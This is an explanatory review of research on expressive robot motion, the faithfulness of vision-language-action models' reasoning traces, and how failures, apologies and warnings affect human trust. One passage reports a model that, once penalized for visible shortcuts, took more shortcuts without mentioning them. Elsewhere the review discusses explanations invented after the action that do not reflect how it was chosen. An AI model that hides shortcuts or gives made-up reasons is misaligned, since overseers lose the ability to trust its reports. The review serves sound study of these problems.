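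When shown attempts, 95% of people identified the robot's goal correctly, compared with 60% when shown repeated failures. The cause was harder to identify. People ranked several possible causes, including a mechanical fault and waiting for permission, and the average rank of the correct cause improved from 3.0 to 2.0. One alternative was that the robot wasn't strong enough, which the method can't distinguish from the cup being too heavy. The difference hardly matters to a helper, who would lift the cup in either case.

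When people compared the two kinds of motion directly, they were more willing to help the robot that made attempts and to work with it in the future.

The software usually takes between half a second and a few seconds to compute an attempt, so a robot could do this during a task. But the robot must first detect that it is stuck, so the attempt explains a failure rather than warning of one. Kwon and colleagues also say that the method can't express problems with grasping or perception, so a kitchen robot that can't keep its grip on a bowl, or can't find it, would still have to say so in words.

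### Behaviors written by a language model

Designing such movements one state at a time is slow, and people may want a robot to express many other things. Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 create the behaviors. Their system, GenEM, starts from a written instruction or social situation, such as "A person walking by waves at you", and calls the model several times:

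- The model reasons about what a person would do, such as making eye contact and nodding.
- It adapts this to the robot's body. A robot without a mouth might replace a smile with a pattern on its light strip.
- It writes code that uses the robot's existing functions for moving its head and base, speaking and changing its lights.
- If a user asks for changes, it revises the plan or the code.

The intermediate steps made the code more reliable. In five tries at each of ten behaviors, GenEM produced working code 44 times out of 50, compared with 34 when GPT-4 went straight from the instruction to code. The single-step version never produced working code for saying "excuse me" or following someone.

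Mahadevan and colleagues compared the behaviors with ones designed by a professional animator. People watched videos and rated how competent the robot seemed and how well they understood it. The table shows how many behaviors differed significantly on at least one rating.

| Study | GenEM version | Better than the animator's | Worse than the animator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people, behaviors created from short instructions | Without feedback | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
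| 30 people, behaviors created from short instructions | With feedback | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 24 people, behaviors meant to resemble the animator's | Without feedback | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 24 people, behaviors meant to resemble the animator's | With feedback | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

These results are good for a system that needs no animator, but they don't show that it matches one. Most comparisons found no significant difference, but small studies can miss a real difference. Equivalence tests, with a margin of half a point on a seven-point scale, did not find any of the behaviors equivalent. People also selected the best of several GenEM versions before the studies, so a user's first result might be worse.

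A few of the behaviors express a state. To show that it had made a recoverable mistake, a simulated four-legged robot turned away, lowered itself and flashed red lights, then returned to its original position and flashed green. It did this because the instruction described such a mistake; it had not detected one itself.

More recent systems connect this kind of planning to learned movement. In *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 chooses actions such as "approach" or "wait", along with a style and intensity, and the VLA π0.5 turns them into movements of a small wheeled robot with an arm. If the user interrupts, GPT-5.2 replaces the rest of the plan. *EmoPose* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a more cautious design, in which a VLM chooses gestures for a humanoid from a fixed library, and ordinary software checks the plan and computes the joint movements.

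Pashangpour and colleagues demonstrated their robot to a class of 23 engineering students. When a researcher gave it unclear commands, it expressed confusion. The students' median response was 4 out of 5 for the statement that the robot clearly communicated when it didn't understand a request. The students only watched, and they had no other robot to compare it with.

Pashangpour and colleagues conclude that most students found the robot predictable, but this is doubtful. The median was also 4 for the statement that the robot did *not* behave predictably, which suggests that most found it unpredictable. The researchers themselves interpret a 4 on another negative statement, about not trusting the robot to hold objects safely, as a sign of reservations.

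### Whether the expression follows the policy's uncertainty

Recognition studies show that people can identify a state that a researcher, an animator or a language model chose for the robot to express. They do not test whether the expression matches the policy's actual chance of failure, and it is useful as a warning only if it does.

Suppose a robot attempts 100 grasps and fails at 20. One version hesitates before 24 grasps chosen at random, so a grasp that follows a hesitation has a 20% chance of failing. Another version hesitates before 16 of the 20 failures and 8 of the 80 successes. In that version, a grasp has a 67% chance of failing if the robot hesitates and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Both versions would do equally well in a recognition study, because their hesitations look the same.

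None of the recent systems described here makes this connection. Bector and colleagues set the values for each movement by hand and acknowledge that their model doesn't yet compute them from the robot's perception. GenEM starts from an instruction. In ExpressMM, GPT-5.2 decides when to express confusion without a separate measure of uncertainty.

An older and much simpler robot does use a measured estimate. In *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It* (Hough and Schlangen, 2017), a machine with a magnet picked up puzzle pieces in response to spoken German instructions. After each word, software estimated the probability that the speaker meant each piece. The robot's confidence was the gap between the two most likely pieces. It moved faster when its confidence was higher, and it waited above a piece before acting:

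waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − confidence)

If the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.34, the gap is 0.14 and the robot waits 2.6 seconds. With 0.81 and 0.09, it waits 0.8 seconds.

Eleven people watched videos and rated how confident the robot seemed. Their ratings correlated with its measured confidence at 0.73, compared with 0.40 for a version with a fixed top speed and waiting time. The lower correlation was probably still above zero because that version also changed direction when the speaker corrected it, which is a sign of uncertainty.

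This evidence is encouraging but limited. The analysis treats 88 ratings from 11 people as if they were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. When the robot was waiting to hear where to put a piece, its "confidence" depended only on a timer and began to fall after four seconds of silence. Hough and Schlangen also didn't test whether low confidence predicted mistakes, so people may have accurately read a confidence level that was a poor guide to whether the robot was right.

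A limited search of work since 2025 found no robot driven by a foundation model that makes the same connection, though the components exist. The help scores from INSIGHT or SAFE could determine how long an arm pauses before a grasp. Bector and colleagues suggest converting estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into levels of commitment and vigilance. Any error in the estimate would carry over into the movement, so if INSIGHT missed a step that needed help, the arm would look confident.

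Researchers could test such a robot by showing people videos of real attempts, stopping each video just before the grasp, and asking whether the grasp will succeed. A control group would watch a robot that pauses at random. If both groups predict failures equally well, people are learning nothing about the policy from the pauses.

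## Explanations, and whether they reflect how the action was chosen

A robot can also give reasons for its actions. As with a hesitation, people may find a reason convincing even if it has no connection to what happened inside the policy. Suppose a robot says it is moving the cereal box because the box is in front of the bowl. Anyone who can see the box will accept that, but the policy may be moving it only because every demonstration started with moving the box.

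### Before, during and after the action

Before it acts, a robot can announce a plan, such as "I'll move the cereal box and then pick up the bowl." People can check the plan by watching what the robot does. While it acts, a VLA can write a reasoning trace about what it sees, what it has finished and what comes next. The part of the model that generates movements usually receives the trace as an input, so the trace can influence the action, but it doesn't have to. After acting, the robot can explain what it did. That explanation can't have caused the action, but it may be accurate, and it may help someone fix a failure or restore their trust in the robot.

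Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of a robot packing a suitcase for a trip to London. The reasoning model, ER 1.5, looks up the itinerary and the weather and plans steps such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA then writes a trace of shorter steps, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and sometimes single motions, such as "move the gripper to the left".

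A robot may fail to carry out even a sensible plan. In tests of long tasks, 22% of this system's subtasks failed. In 9% of subtasks, ER 1.5 gave a wrong plan or instruction; in another 9%, the VLA failed to carry out the step; and in 4%, the system misjudged when a step was finished.

### Training a VLA to write a trace

Most robot demonstrations come with one instruction and no reasoning, so developers have to add the reasoning later. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide a video of each demonstration into steps, each with a one-sentence description and an end time. People then checked the results. Each training trace lists the whole plan, what the robot has done and what it needs to do now.

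The researchers fine-tuned the VLA π0 on these traces and the matching movements. Like the VLM in *Ask-to-Clarify*, the model uses markers to switch between text and movements. Training reduces a combined error:

total error = 0.5 × error in the text + 0.5 × error in the movements

This sum does not make the movements depend on the text, because a model can reduce the text error by describing the scene well and the movement error by working directly from the images. *ARC* (2026) found signs of this in VLAs trained on two common kinds of trace, where the movement generator attended mostly to the images and little to the text. It attended more to traces that linked each action to its cause and intended effect. However, attention shows only where a network gets information, not how that information changes the action.

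The training traces are also a doubtful record of anyone's reasons, because their writer already knew what happened next. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini to annotate recordings of human driving. Gemini was given the path the car took over the following six seconds, but had to justify the maneuver from the scene alone, without mentioning that path. A model trained on these examples learns from explanations that Gemini made up afterwards but worded as if they came before the maneuver.

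### The evidence from Gemini Robotics 1.5

Google DeepMind tested its VLA with and without thinking on multi-step tasks such as sorting clothes by color. Thinking considerably raised the robots' progress score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The company attributes the gain to splitting a hard problem into two easier ones. The model first uses its language ability to turn the instruction into short steps, and then only has to translate simple phrases into movements.

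*Gemini Robotics 1.5* also presents the traces as a way for people to inspect the robot's plans and predict its next actions. It supports this with examples, which it calls qualitative evidence. In one, a humanoid robot packs objects into a bag. Once it has grasped a tennis ball, its trace changes from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag. When a water bottle slips from its right hand and lands near its left, the next trace is about picking up the bottle with the left hand.

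The traces kept up with events, but that could also happen if the text and the movements each responded separately to the camera image. To measure the benefit, researchers could have people predict the robot's next movement with and without the trace. They could also change the trace and see whether the movement changes.

### Useful, plausible and faithful reasoning

A reasoning trace is useful if the robot performs better with it, plausible if it sounds right to people, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

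Written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the robot chose its action. Learning to write it may improve how the policy represents a scene, and the policy can then act on that representation directly. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps when it shapes these representations, and that more length or detail alone is not enough.

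*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives an example of plausible reasoning that doesn't match the action. When researchers added a small sideways offset to the data a driving model received as text, its reasoning stayed correct ("continue accelerating and minor steer"), but its planned path became dangerous.

Reasoning can also control the action and make it worse. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning trace with an incorrect one and left the image unchanged. The model's score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%, so it had relied heavily on the text.

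Foutter and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with a car that changes lanes and explains that a fallen tree is blocking its original lane. If the tree is the reason, removing it from the picture should make the car stay in that lane. If the car still changes lanes, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

If the car does go straight on, the tree affected the car's action, but the policy may have reacted to the tree in the image and written the sentence about it separately. To test whether the text had any effect, researchers have to keep the image the same and change the text.

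### Choosing an action that matches the plan

Wu and colleagues define faithfulness more narrowly, as whether the robot's actions bring about the outcome that its text describes. They call any mismatch the faithfulness gap. When they trained their VLA on ten simulated tasks, its written plans for those tasks were always correct, and most failures happened because its movements didn't carry them out. For example, the robot might write that it needs to pick up the soup, but then grasp the cream cheese instead.

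Their method, SEAL, closes the gap while the robot is running, without further training:

- The VLA writes the next step of its plan and samples ten different action sequences for it.
- A simulator predicts the result of each sequence, up to the point where the VLA would start writing again.
- A VLM, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan.
- The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

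SEAL succeeded in 94–97% of trials on familiar tasks, and stayed above 91% when the researchers reworded the instructions or described the objects differently. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15%. Its success rate fell to 45% when the background and camera angle changed, but that was more than 17% ahead of the next-best method.

These tests took place in simulation, and SEAL predicted outcomes with copies of the same simulator, so its predictions were about as accurate as possible. A real robot would need a learned world model, whose predictions would be less reliable. SEAL also can't help if none of the ten sequences carries out the plan.

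Wu and colleagues make the plan a better forecast of the robot's actions, but a plan can come true without having caused the movements. Suppose a policy ignores the plan's text and reaches for the soup half the time and the cream cheese the other half. Among ten samples, the chance of at least one reach for the soup is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. With accurate predictions and judgments, the robot would nearly always carry out its plan, even though the text had no influence on how the policy generated any of the movements.

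The plan does affect the system as a whole, because GPT-4o uses it to choose among the samples, but that doesn't explain why the policy produced those samples. The forecast may be enough for a bystander who wants to know where the arm is going, but not for an engineer who wants to know why it keeps reaching for the cream cheese.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

Some researchers try to improve the model's reasoning during training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a driving model for predicting a path close to the one a human drove. Foutter and colleagues asked whether better paths come with better reasoning. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs, from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving cases. For each case, an annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed and whether each fitted the scene.

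Better explanations were only weakly linked to better driving paths. The paths' sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the newer version of the model also gave the better explanation. But the paths often improved when the explanation stayed the same or got worse, so a model can learn to drive better without learning to explain itself better.

The researchers then trained their own planner to write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it outputs a path. For the fallen tree, it might describe the tree and the clear lane beside it, explain that changing lanes would avoid the tree, choose "lane change left" and output a path that moves left. Five checks test whether these parts agree with each other and with the image.

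To automate the checks, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples and trained a smaller VLM, Pinocchio, on the labels. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of the judgments, depending on the check. Pinocchio acts as a critic, a model that scores another model's output during training. The planner's reward combines the accuracy of its path, a bonus for the right format and a score for its reasoning:

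reasoning score = sum over the five checks of log(Pinocchio's probability that the parts agree)

If Pinocchio gives all five checks a probability of 0.9, the score is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score is −2.72, so a single clear contradiction lowers the score sharply even when everything else fits.

The table shows how often responses from this planner and two others passed each check on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The researchers rewarded one of the other planners for its path, and the second for both its path and reasoning that resembled an expert's.

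| What has to agree | Rewarded for path | Also rewarded for expert-like reasoning | Also rewarded by Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Scene description and justification | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and decision | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Decision and path | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
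| All of these | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error (lower is better) | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent responses by 18 percentage points over the planner rewarded for its path, and by 4 points over the one rewarded for expert-like reasoning, but its path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. Its largest gains over the second planner were in the two checks that involve the path, which matter most to someone trying to predict what the car will do. However, Gemini both labeled Pinocchio's training data and graded the final results, so part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's standards.

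Foutter and colleagues also ran a version of the fallen-tree test in reverse. They had Gemini add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes and counted how often the reasoning identified the hazard and the path changed accordingly. Both happened in 7.6% of cases for the planner trained with Pinocchio and 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The study reports this as a 1.6-fold gain, but the percentages correspond to about five scenes and three, so the difference could easily be chance.

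The test also scored the path and the reasoning separately. The Pinocchio planner's path responded suitably to the hazard in 31.8% of cases, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2%. So in at least 13.6% of cases, the path responded to a hazard that the reasoning had not dealt with properly, which means the planner must sometimes have acted on information that didn't pass through its text.

### Why passing every check isn't enough

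Foutter and colleagues show that a trace must pass the checks to be faithful, but passing them doesn't guarantee that it is. Under their strict definition of faithfulness, each part of the trace depends only on the part before it, and the path depends only on the final decision. If a perfect judge found that the decision was "lane change left" but the path went straight on, the decision couldn't have produced the path in the way the definition requires, so the trace wouldn't be faithful.

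A written trace can fit a robot's path without reflecting how the policy chose it. The policy could choose the path directly from the image and separately write a description, a justification and a decision that all fit it. The trace would then pass every consistency check, even though deleting it would leave the path unchanged.

Even the claim that the checks are necessary depends on the strict definition, which assumes that each step follows sensibly from the last. Suppose a policy misclassifies a shadow as a fallen tree and therefore swerves. Its trace would fail the check against the image but correctly explain why the car swerved. An engineer would learn more from that trace than from one with a better but made-up reason.

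A reward for consistency could encourage such invented reasons. When the justification and the path disagree, a model can improve its score by changing either one to match the other. The critic can't distinguish these changes, and rewriting the justification may be easier if the path is already accurate. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that accidentally penalizing a model's written reasoning for shortcuts reduced openly discussed shortcuts by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

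### Editing the trace and watching the action

An intervention test changes the trace, keeps everything else the same and measures how the action changes. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on driving VLAs in a simulator. As a control, it replaced each trace with an identical copy, which made no difference in any of 24 experiments.

A model called ORION looked the most faithful going by agreement alone. Its stated intentions to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its driving 74–100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then inserted a trace that ORION had once written while braking. On average, this shortened the distance it planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.44 meters. But the trace's meaning apparently wasn't the reason, because the same words in random order shortened the distance by 0.43 meters, and the word "depicts"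 repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 meters.

Alpamayo 1.5's actions often matched its own text less well, partly because the text kept calling for braking after the car had almost stopped. Yet the text's meaning did affect its plans. Over two seconds, a trace about a pedestrian shortened the planned distance by 0.35 meters and one about a car ahead shortened it by 0.39 meters, while one about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 meters. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the trace about a nonexistent car, the model had covered 20.1 meters less than usual. Nguyen and colleagues treat these effects as upper limits, because the simulator looked unlike Alpamayo's training data and probably weakened its use of the images.

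When a policy follows its written reasoning, correcting that reasoning can make the policy safer. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, trained a separate model to detect when a VLA's reasoning was going wrong and steer it toward better wording. With Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct reasoning traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult driving clips, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

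With the same method, DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, became much more accurate in stating whether it was holding an object (from 69.3% to 90.2% correct), but its success rate stayed at about 78%. Without steering, when it wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in the rest. Some of the stillness may be harmless, since the model can write that it will grasp an object before the arm reaches it, but this explanation fits the opposite movements less well.

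Karnik and colleagues also replaced DeepThinkVLA's traces in 100 simulated runs.

| Text given to the movement generator | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 86% |
| A correct trace | 89% |
| Its own trace with the action reversed ("release" for "grasp") | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No trace | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The edits did change some gripper commands, but not in the direction the new text called for.

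DeepThinkVLA does not always ignore its trace, however. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten tasks that share one scene, so the robot can tell which task to do only from language. With correct instructions, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of runs. When the instruction named the wrong object and the model wrote its trace from that instruction, success fell to 11.5%. With the same wrong instruction but a trace written from the correct instruction, success rose to 59.3%.

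The two studies' results probably differ because Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the movement generator could get the goal from it or from the scene. Trinh and colleagues made the trace the only text that still named the right goal. DeepThinkVLA's trace can therefore influence which task the robot does but still be a poor guide to its gripper's next movement.

The same kind of test works for plans that aren't written in words. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the VLA π0.5 so that one part planned waypoints, which specify where the arm should go next, and another part generated the movements. They then replaced each waypoint with the arm's current position. This changed the movements only 0.6% as much as rerunning the model with different random noise did, and success on long simulated tasks stayed at 91.0%. If people had been shown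 this robot's waypoints, they would have seen a plan that hardly affected its movements.

Simply giving the destination more influence reduced success to 15%, because the movement generator followed it too closely and made too little use of the camera images. Xie and colleagues then limited when the destination could affect the movement and added noise to the destination during training, so that the model still had to use the images. Success reached 96.2%, and erasing the destinations now reduced it by 7.4 percentage points, so the plan had become both more useful and more closely tied to the action.

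### Reasoning that leaves nothing to read

Some developers are moving away from written traces because text is slow to generate and too coarse for controlling movement. A step such as "pick up the soup" can cover many action chunks and gives little detail about what the gripper should do in the next half-second.

In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026), a policy reasons in vectors, lists of numbers that it never turns into text. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model also has to predict the right actions from these vectors, which encourages reasoning that another model could use. On two real robots, the policy's average subtask success rate was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than that of π0.5. The vectors may well be closer to the real causes of the action than a written trace, but a person next to the robot can't read them.

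*Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) presents a method that uses reasoning only during training, so the robot produces no reasoning text when it runs. Lin and colleagues keep the text but have the model choose its action first and explain it afterwards. In both driving and robot manipulation, this order outperformed reasoning first and not reasoning at all. Changing the order also changed how the models were trained, so the timing of the text may not account for the whole gain.

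The explanation then has no influence on the action it describes, although it could read the same as one from a model that reasons first. The fallen-tree test still works on such a policy, because it requires only an image to edit and an action to observe. Editing the explanation would reveal nothing, because the model writes it after choosing the action.

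## How these signals affect trust, reliance and joint work

A robot's explanation can change how people respond to the robot even if it has nothing to do with how the policy chose an action. People may like the robot more, trust it more, step in at better moments or finish the job sooner. Studies often merge these outcomes, but a signal can improve some and worsen others.

### Four outcomes

- Liking is whether people enjoy working with the robot and would do so again.
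- Reported trust is how reliable and competent they say it is.
- Appropriate reliance means depending on the robot when it is likely to succeed and stepping in when it is not.
- Team performance is how well and how quickly the person and the robot do the job together.

Imagine two identical robots that each attempt 100 grasps and would fail at 20 without help. One is silent, so its user watches closely and steps in when a grasp looks shaky. The other says "I have a secure grip" before every grasp, whether or not it does. Suppose that stepping in takes ten seconds and always prevents a drop, and that each dropped bowl takes two minutes to sweep up. The results might look like this:

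| | Silent robot | Reassuring robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, out of 7 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Failures the user prevents | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Needless interventions | 6 | 1 |
| Bowls dropped | 6 | 17 |
| Time lost | 15 minutes | 35 minutes |

The reassuring robot would score higher on a trust questionnaire, although its user relies on it too much and loses more than twice as much time as the other robot's user. A third robot might warn its user before 16 of the 20 failures and 8 of the 80 successes. A user who stepped in at every warning would lose only 12 minutes, but hearing 24 warnings might well lower the trust they reported.

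### A robot that admits its mistakes

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied how people rate a robot that shows it has noticed its own failure. Each of 54 people solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot. A tangram has seven flat pieces that fill an outline, and the robot placed four of them. The researchers programmed it to fail once in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, in one of three ways:

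- It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece.
- It made a planning error and put a small triangle where the parallelogram belonged.
- It didn't fully close its gripper, and carried on as if it had picked up the piece.

Thirty-six people saw one failure of each type, and 18 saw the same type three times. Everyone also saw three levels of "failure awareness", one for each failure.

| Awareness | What the robot said | What it did about the failure |
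|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partial | Something might have gone wrong, it was sorry, and the person should make any fixes needed | Nothing |
| Full | What had gone wrong, and that it was sorry | Corrected planning and grasping failures (freezing needed no correction) |

After the first puzzle, which had no failures, people rated their trust in the robot at 6.66 out of 7 and its intelligence at 4.67 out of 5. After the first failure, the averages fell to 5.69 and 4.19.

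When the robot failed to grasp a piece, people rated its trustworthiness and intelligence significantly higher if it showed partial or full awareness than if it showed none. For planning errors, both levels of awareness raised trust, but only full awareness significantly raised perceived intelligence. Awareness made no significant difference when the robot froze. Many people saw the pause as harmless, and one compared it to processing time.

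The fully aware robot also repaired its planning and grasping failures, so people may have rated it more highly because of the repairs. The partially aware robot repaired nothing, yet its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the fully aware one, which suggests that its words accounted for much of its ratings. But those words combined an admission, an apology and a request for help, and the study can't show which of them mattered. The study also had no robot that fixed its mistake without speaking, so it can't show the effect of a repair alone.

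The instructions may also have made the robot's silence look worse. The researchers told people beforehand that the robot could detect some of its mistakes and would try to correct those it fully detected. When the robot made a mistake and said nothing, it had failed both to do the task and to detect the mistake.

Some participants found the robot's request for help clear and were glad to help, while others thought the robot should have fixed the problem itself. With the silent robot, one participant was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not".

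The order of failures had a smaller effect. After the second failure, people who had seen two different types rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same type twice, but this difference disappeared after the third. Variety had no significant effect on trust, but trust fell further when a failure followed a mild one than when it followed a severe one, perhaps because people still expected the robot to do well after a mild failure.

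All of these results are ratings. The researchers did not report whether people stepped in at better moments or finished the puzzles sooner when the robot admitted its mistakes.

### Betting on the robot

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured behavior by having people bet money. They told 326 people online that a robot arm would try to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each of three videos, people bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The score was this rating, made negative if the person bet on the coin, so scores ran from −5 to 5.

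The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed by a success. The table shows how the average score changed between the first bet and the second.

| What the first video showed | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper pushed the bottle instead of picking it up | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| The arm froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| It put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
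| It put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| It put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A success without any failure raised the score by 1.31. The evidence that the five failures had different effects is weak, because the result wasn't quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

People were lenient when the robot did the wrong thing smoothly. Of those who saw it throw away the thermos, 42% said it had completed the task, although the bottle was still on the table. Violette and colleagues suggest that people may give the robot credit for showing that it can pick something up and put it down. Jiang and colleagues found that current VLAs often reach for the usual object when the instruction names another one. People who see this kind of failure may trust the robot too much.

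When the first video ended in success, an earlier failure in that video made no significant difference to the second bet. The remaining two videos showed only successes, and after them 95% of people bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video showed only a failure still had a slightly lower average score (3.88) than everyone else (4.58). The failure itself may not be the reason, because they had also seen one fewer success.

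Betting on the robot is a form of reliance, but the experiment doesn't show whether people relied on it appropriately. The robot succeeded in both later videos whatever had happened before, so betting on it was always the right choice. To test this, researchers would need a robot that sometimes fails and gives a sign beforehand, to see whether people bet against it at the right times.

### Success, apologies and promises

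Trust repair means trying to win back trust after a failure. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes four common verbal methods: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness, and explanations work by giving people information.

Tabatabaei and colleagues summarize several experiments on these methods. In one, detailed explanations of a failure worked better than generic acknowledgments. In another, explanations worked better with an apology. In a third, a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. But in a different experiment, when a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than if it had said nothing after the first failure.

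According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises stop restoring people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity after repeated failures. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes research in which none of the methods tested fully restored trust, but the robot kept making mistakes and may not have left enough time for trust to recover.

An apology can improve people's liking for a robot more than their trust in it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologized with facial expressions and sound. The apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability and abilities. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct its mistake. Optimistic participants accepted single errors as normal and were largely indifferent to the apology.

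By comparison, two successes brought nearly everyone in the betting study back to the robot, without any apology or explanation. This fits a meta-analysis of 69 studies, described in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which found that a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. But Violette and colleagues did not compare an apology with success alone, and their bets aren't comparable with trust ratings, so it isn't clear how much more trust success restores than an apology does.

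A robot can also repair the failure itself. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than those that waited for approval or did nothing. Asking "Shall I pick it up again?" may therefore be a poor choice when the fix is obvious and harmless.

None of these methods makes the robot more likely to succeed next time, so regained trust can be misplaced. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which a robot made a mistake and people later had to decide whether to follow it out of a building in a simulated emergency. More people followed it when it tried to repair their trust during the emergency than when it had tried right after the mistake. If the robot is still likely to get lost, an apology during the emergency will lead more people to follow it the wrong way.

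An explanation is more useful if it helps people predict the next failure. If a robot says "I can't grip wet bowls", users might trust it less overall, but they would know to dry the next bowl first. An apology such as "I'm sorry, I'll be more careful" doesn't help them judge when to step in. Das and colleagues found that giving the reason for a failure helped people choose a solution.

### Warnings given in advance

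A robot can also state its limits before anything goes wrong. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) tested this with 120 people, who each visited a mock restaurant three times and ordered from a robot waiter. The robot used speech recognition and GPT-4 without a hidden operator, so its misunderstandings were real.

When one version of the robot noticed a problem, it only apologized. Another also told the person what it had understood and what it had expected to hear. A third explained at the start that it could seat guests and take orders, but might have trouble understanding them, in which case they should repeat themselves. The table shows the average ratings after the first visit from the 113 people in the analysis.

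| Robot's approach | Enjoyment, out of 5 | Would use it again, out of 5 | Ease of use, out of 5 | Trust in its performance, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 3.34 | 3.48 | 3.74 | 4.59 |
| Explanation after a problem | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.88 | 4.74 |
| Explanation in advance | 3.93 | 4.00 | 3.87 | 4.83 |

Explaining in advance significantly increased enjoyment and willingness to use the robot again, compared with apologies alone, but didn't significantly change trust or ease of use.

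The warning also seems to have changed what people did. Those who heard it spoke in longer sentences from the first visit, averaging 4.6 words instead of 3.9. In ten randomly chosen visits from each group, people who had heard no warning spoke too soon eight times, before the robot was listening, while people who had heard the warning never did. Reimann and colleagues also found that in the lowest-rated visits, when the robot hadn't heard them, people without a warning often seemed confused and waited, while those with a warning repeated what they had said, often with visible frustration. Repeating the order was the right response, though these samples are small.

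A warning about a particular failure may have a different effect from a general statement. Reimann and colleagues cite a study by LeMasurier and colleagues in which people found a robot more trustworthy and intelligent when it explained failures proactively rather than reactively. But if a robot warns that it may drop a bowl, the user should rely on it less for that bowl even if the warning makes them trust the robot more, so one overall trust score can't show both changes.

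### Expressive robots that make errors

Gestures and eye contact can make a robot more engaging, but they may also change how people react when it makes mistakes. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied this with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met a Pepper that nodded, gestured and made eye contact, and half met one that said the same things without moving. A hidden operator controlled both from a script.

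The men talked with Pepper, chose items for surviving on a desert island and ranked paintings. Pepper then argued for different choices, and the researchers counted how often the men changed theirs to match. The first two sessions went smoothly, but in the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons.

The robot's influence on people's choices fell by more than half. With the expressive robot, errors also increased activity in brain regions involved in reasoning about other people. Men with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone that researchers often link to bonding, reported less trust in the expressive robot when it made errors. The researchers think the hormone was a sign of vigilance here, but they used exploratory analyses to link brain activity to the hormone, the hormone to trust, and trust to behavior.

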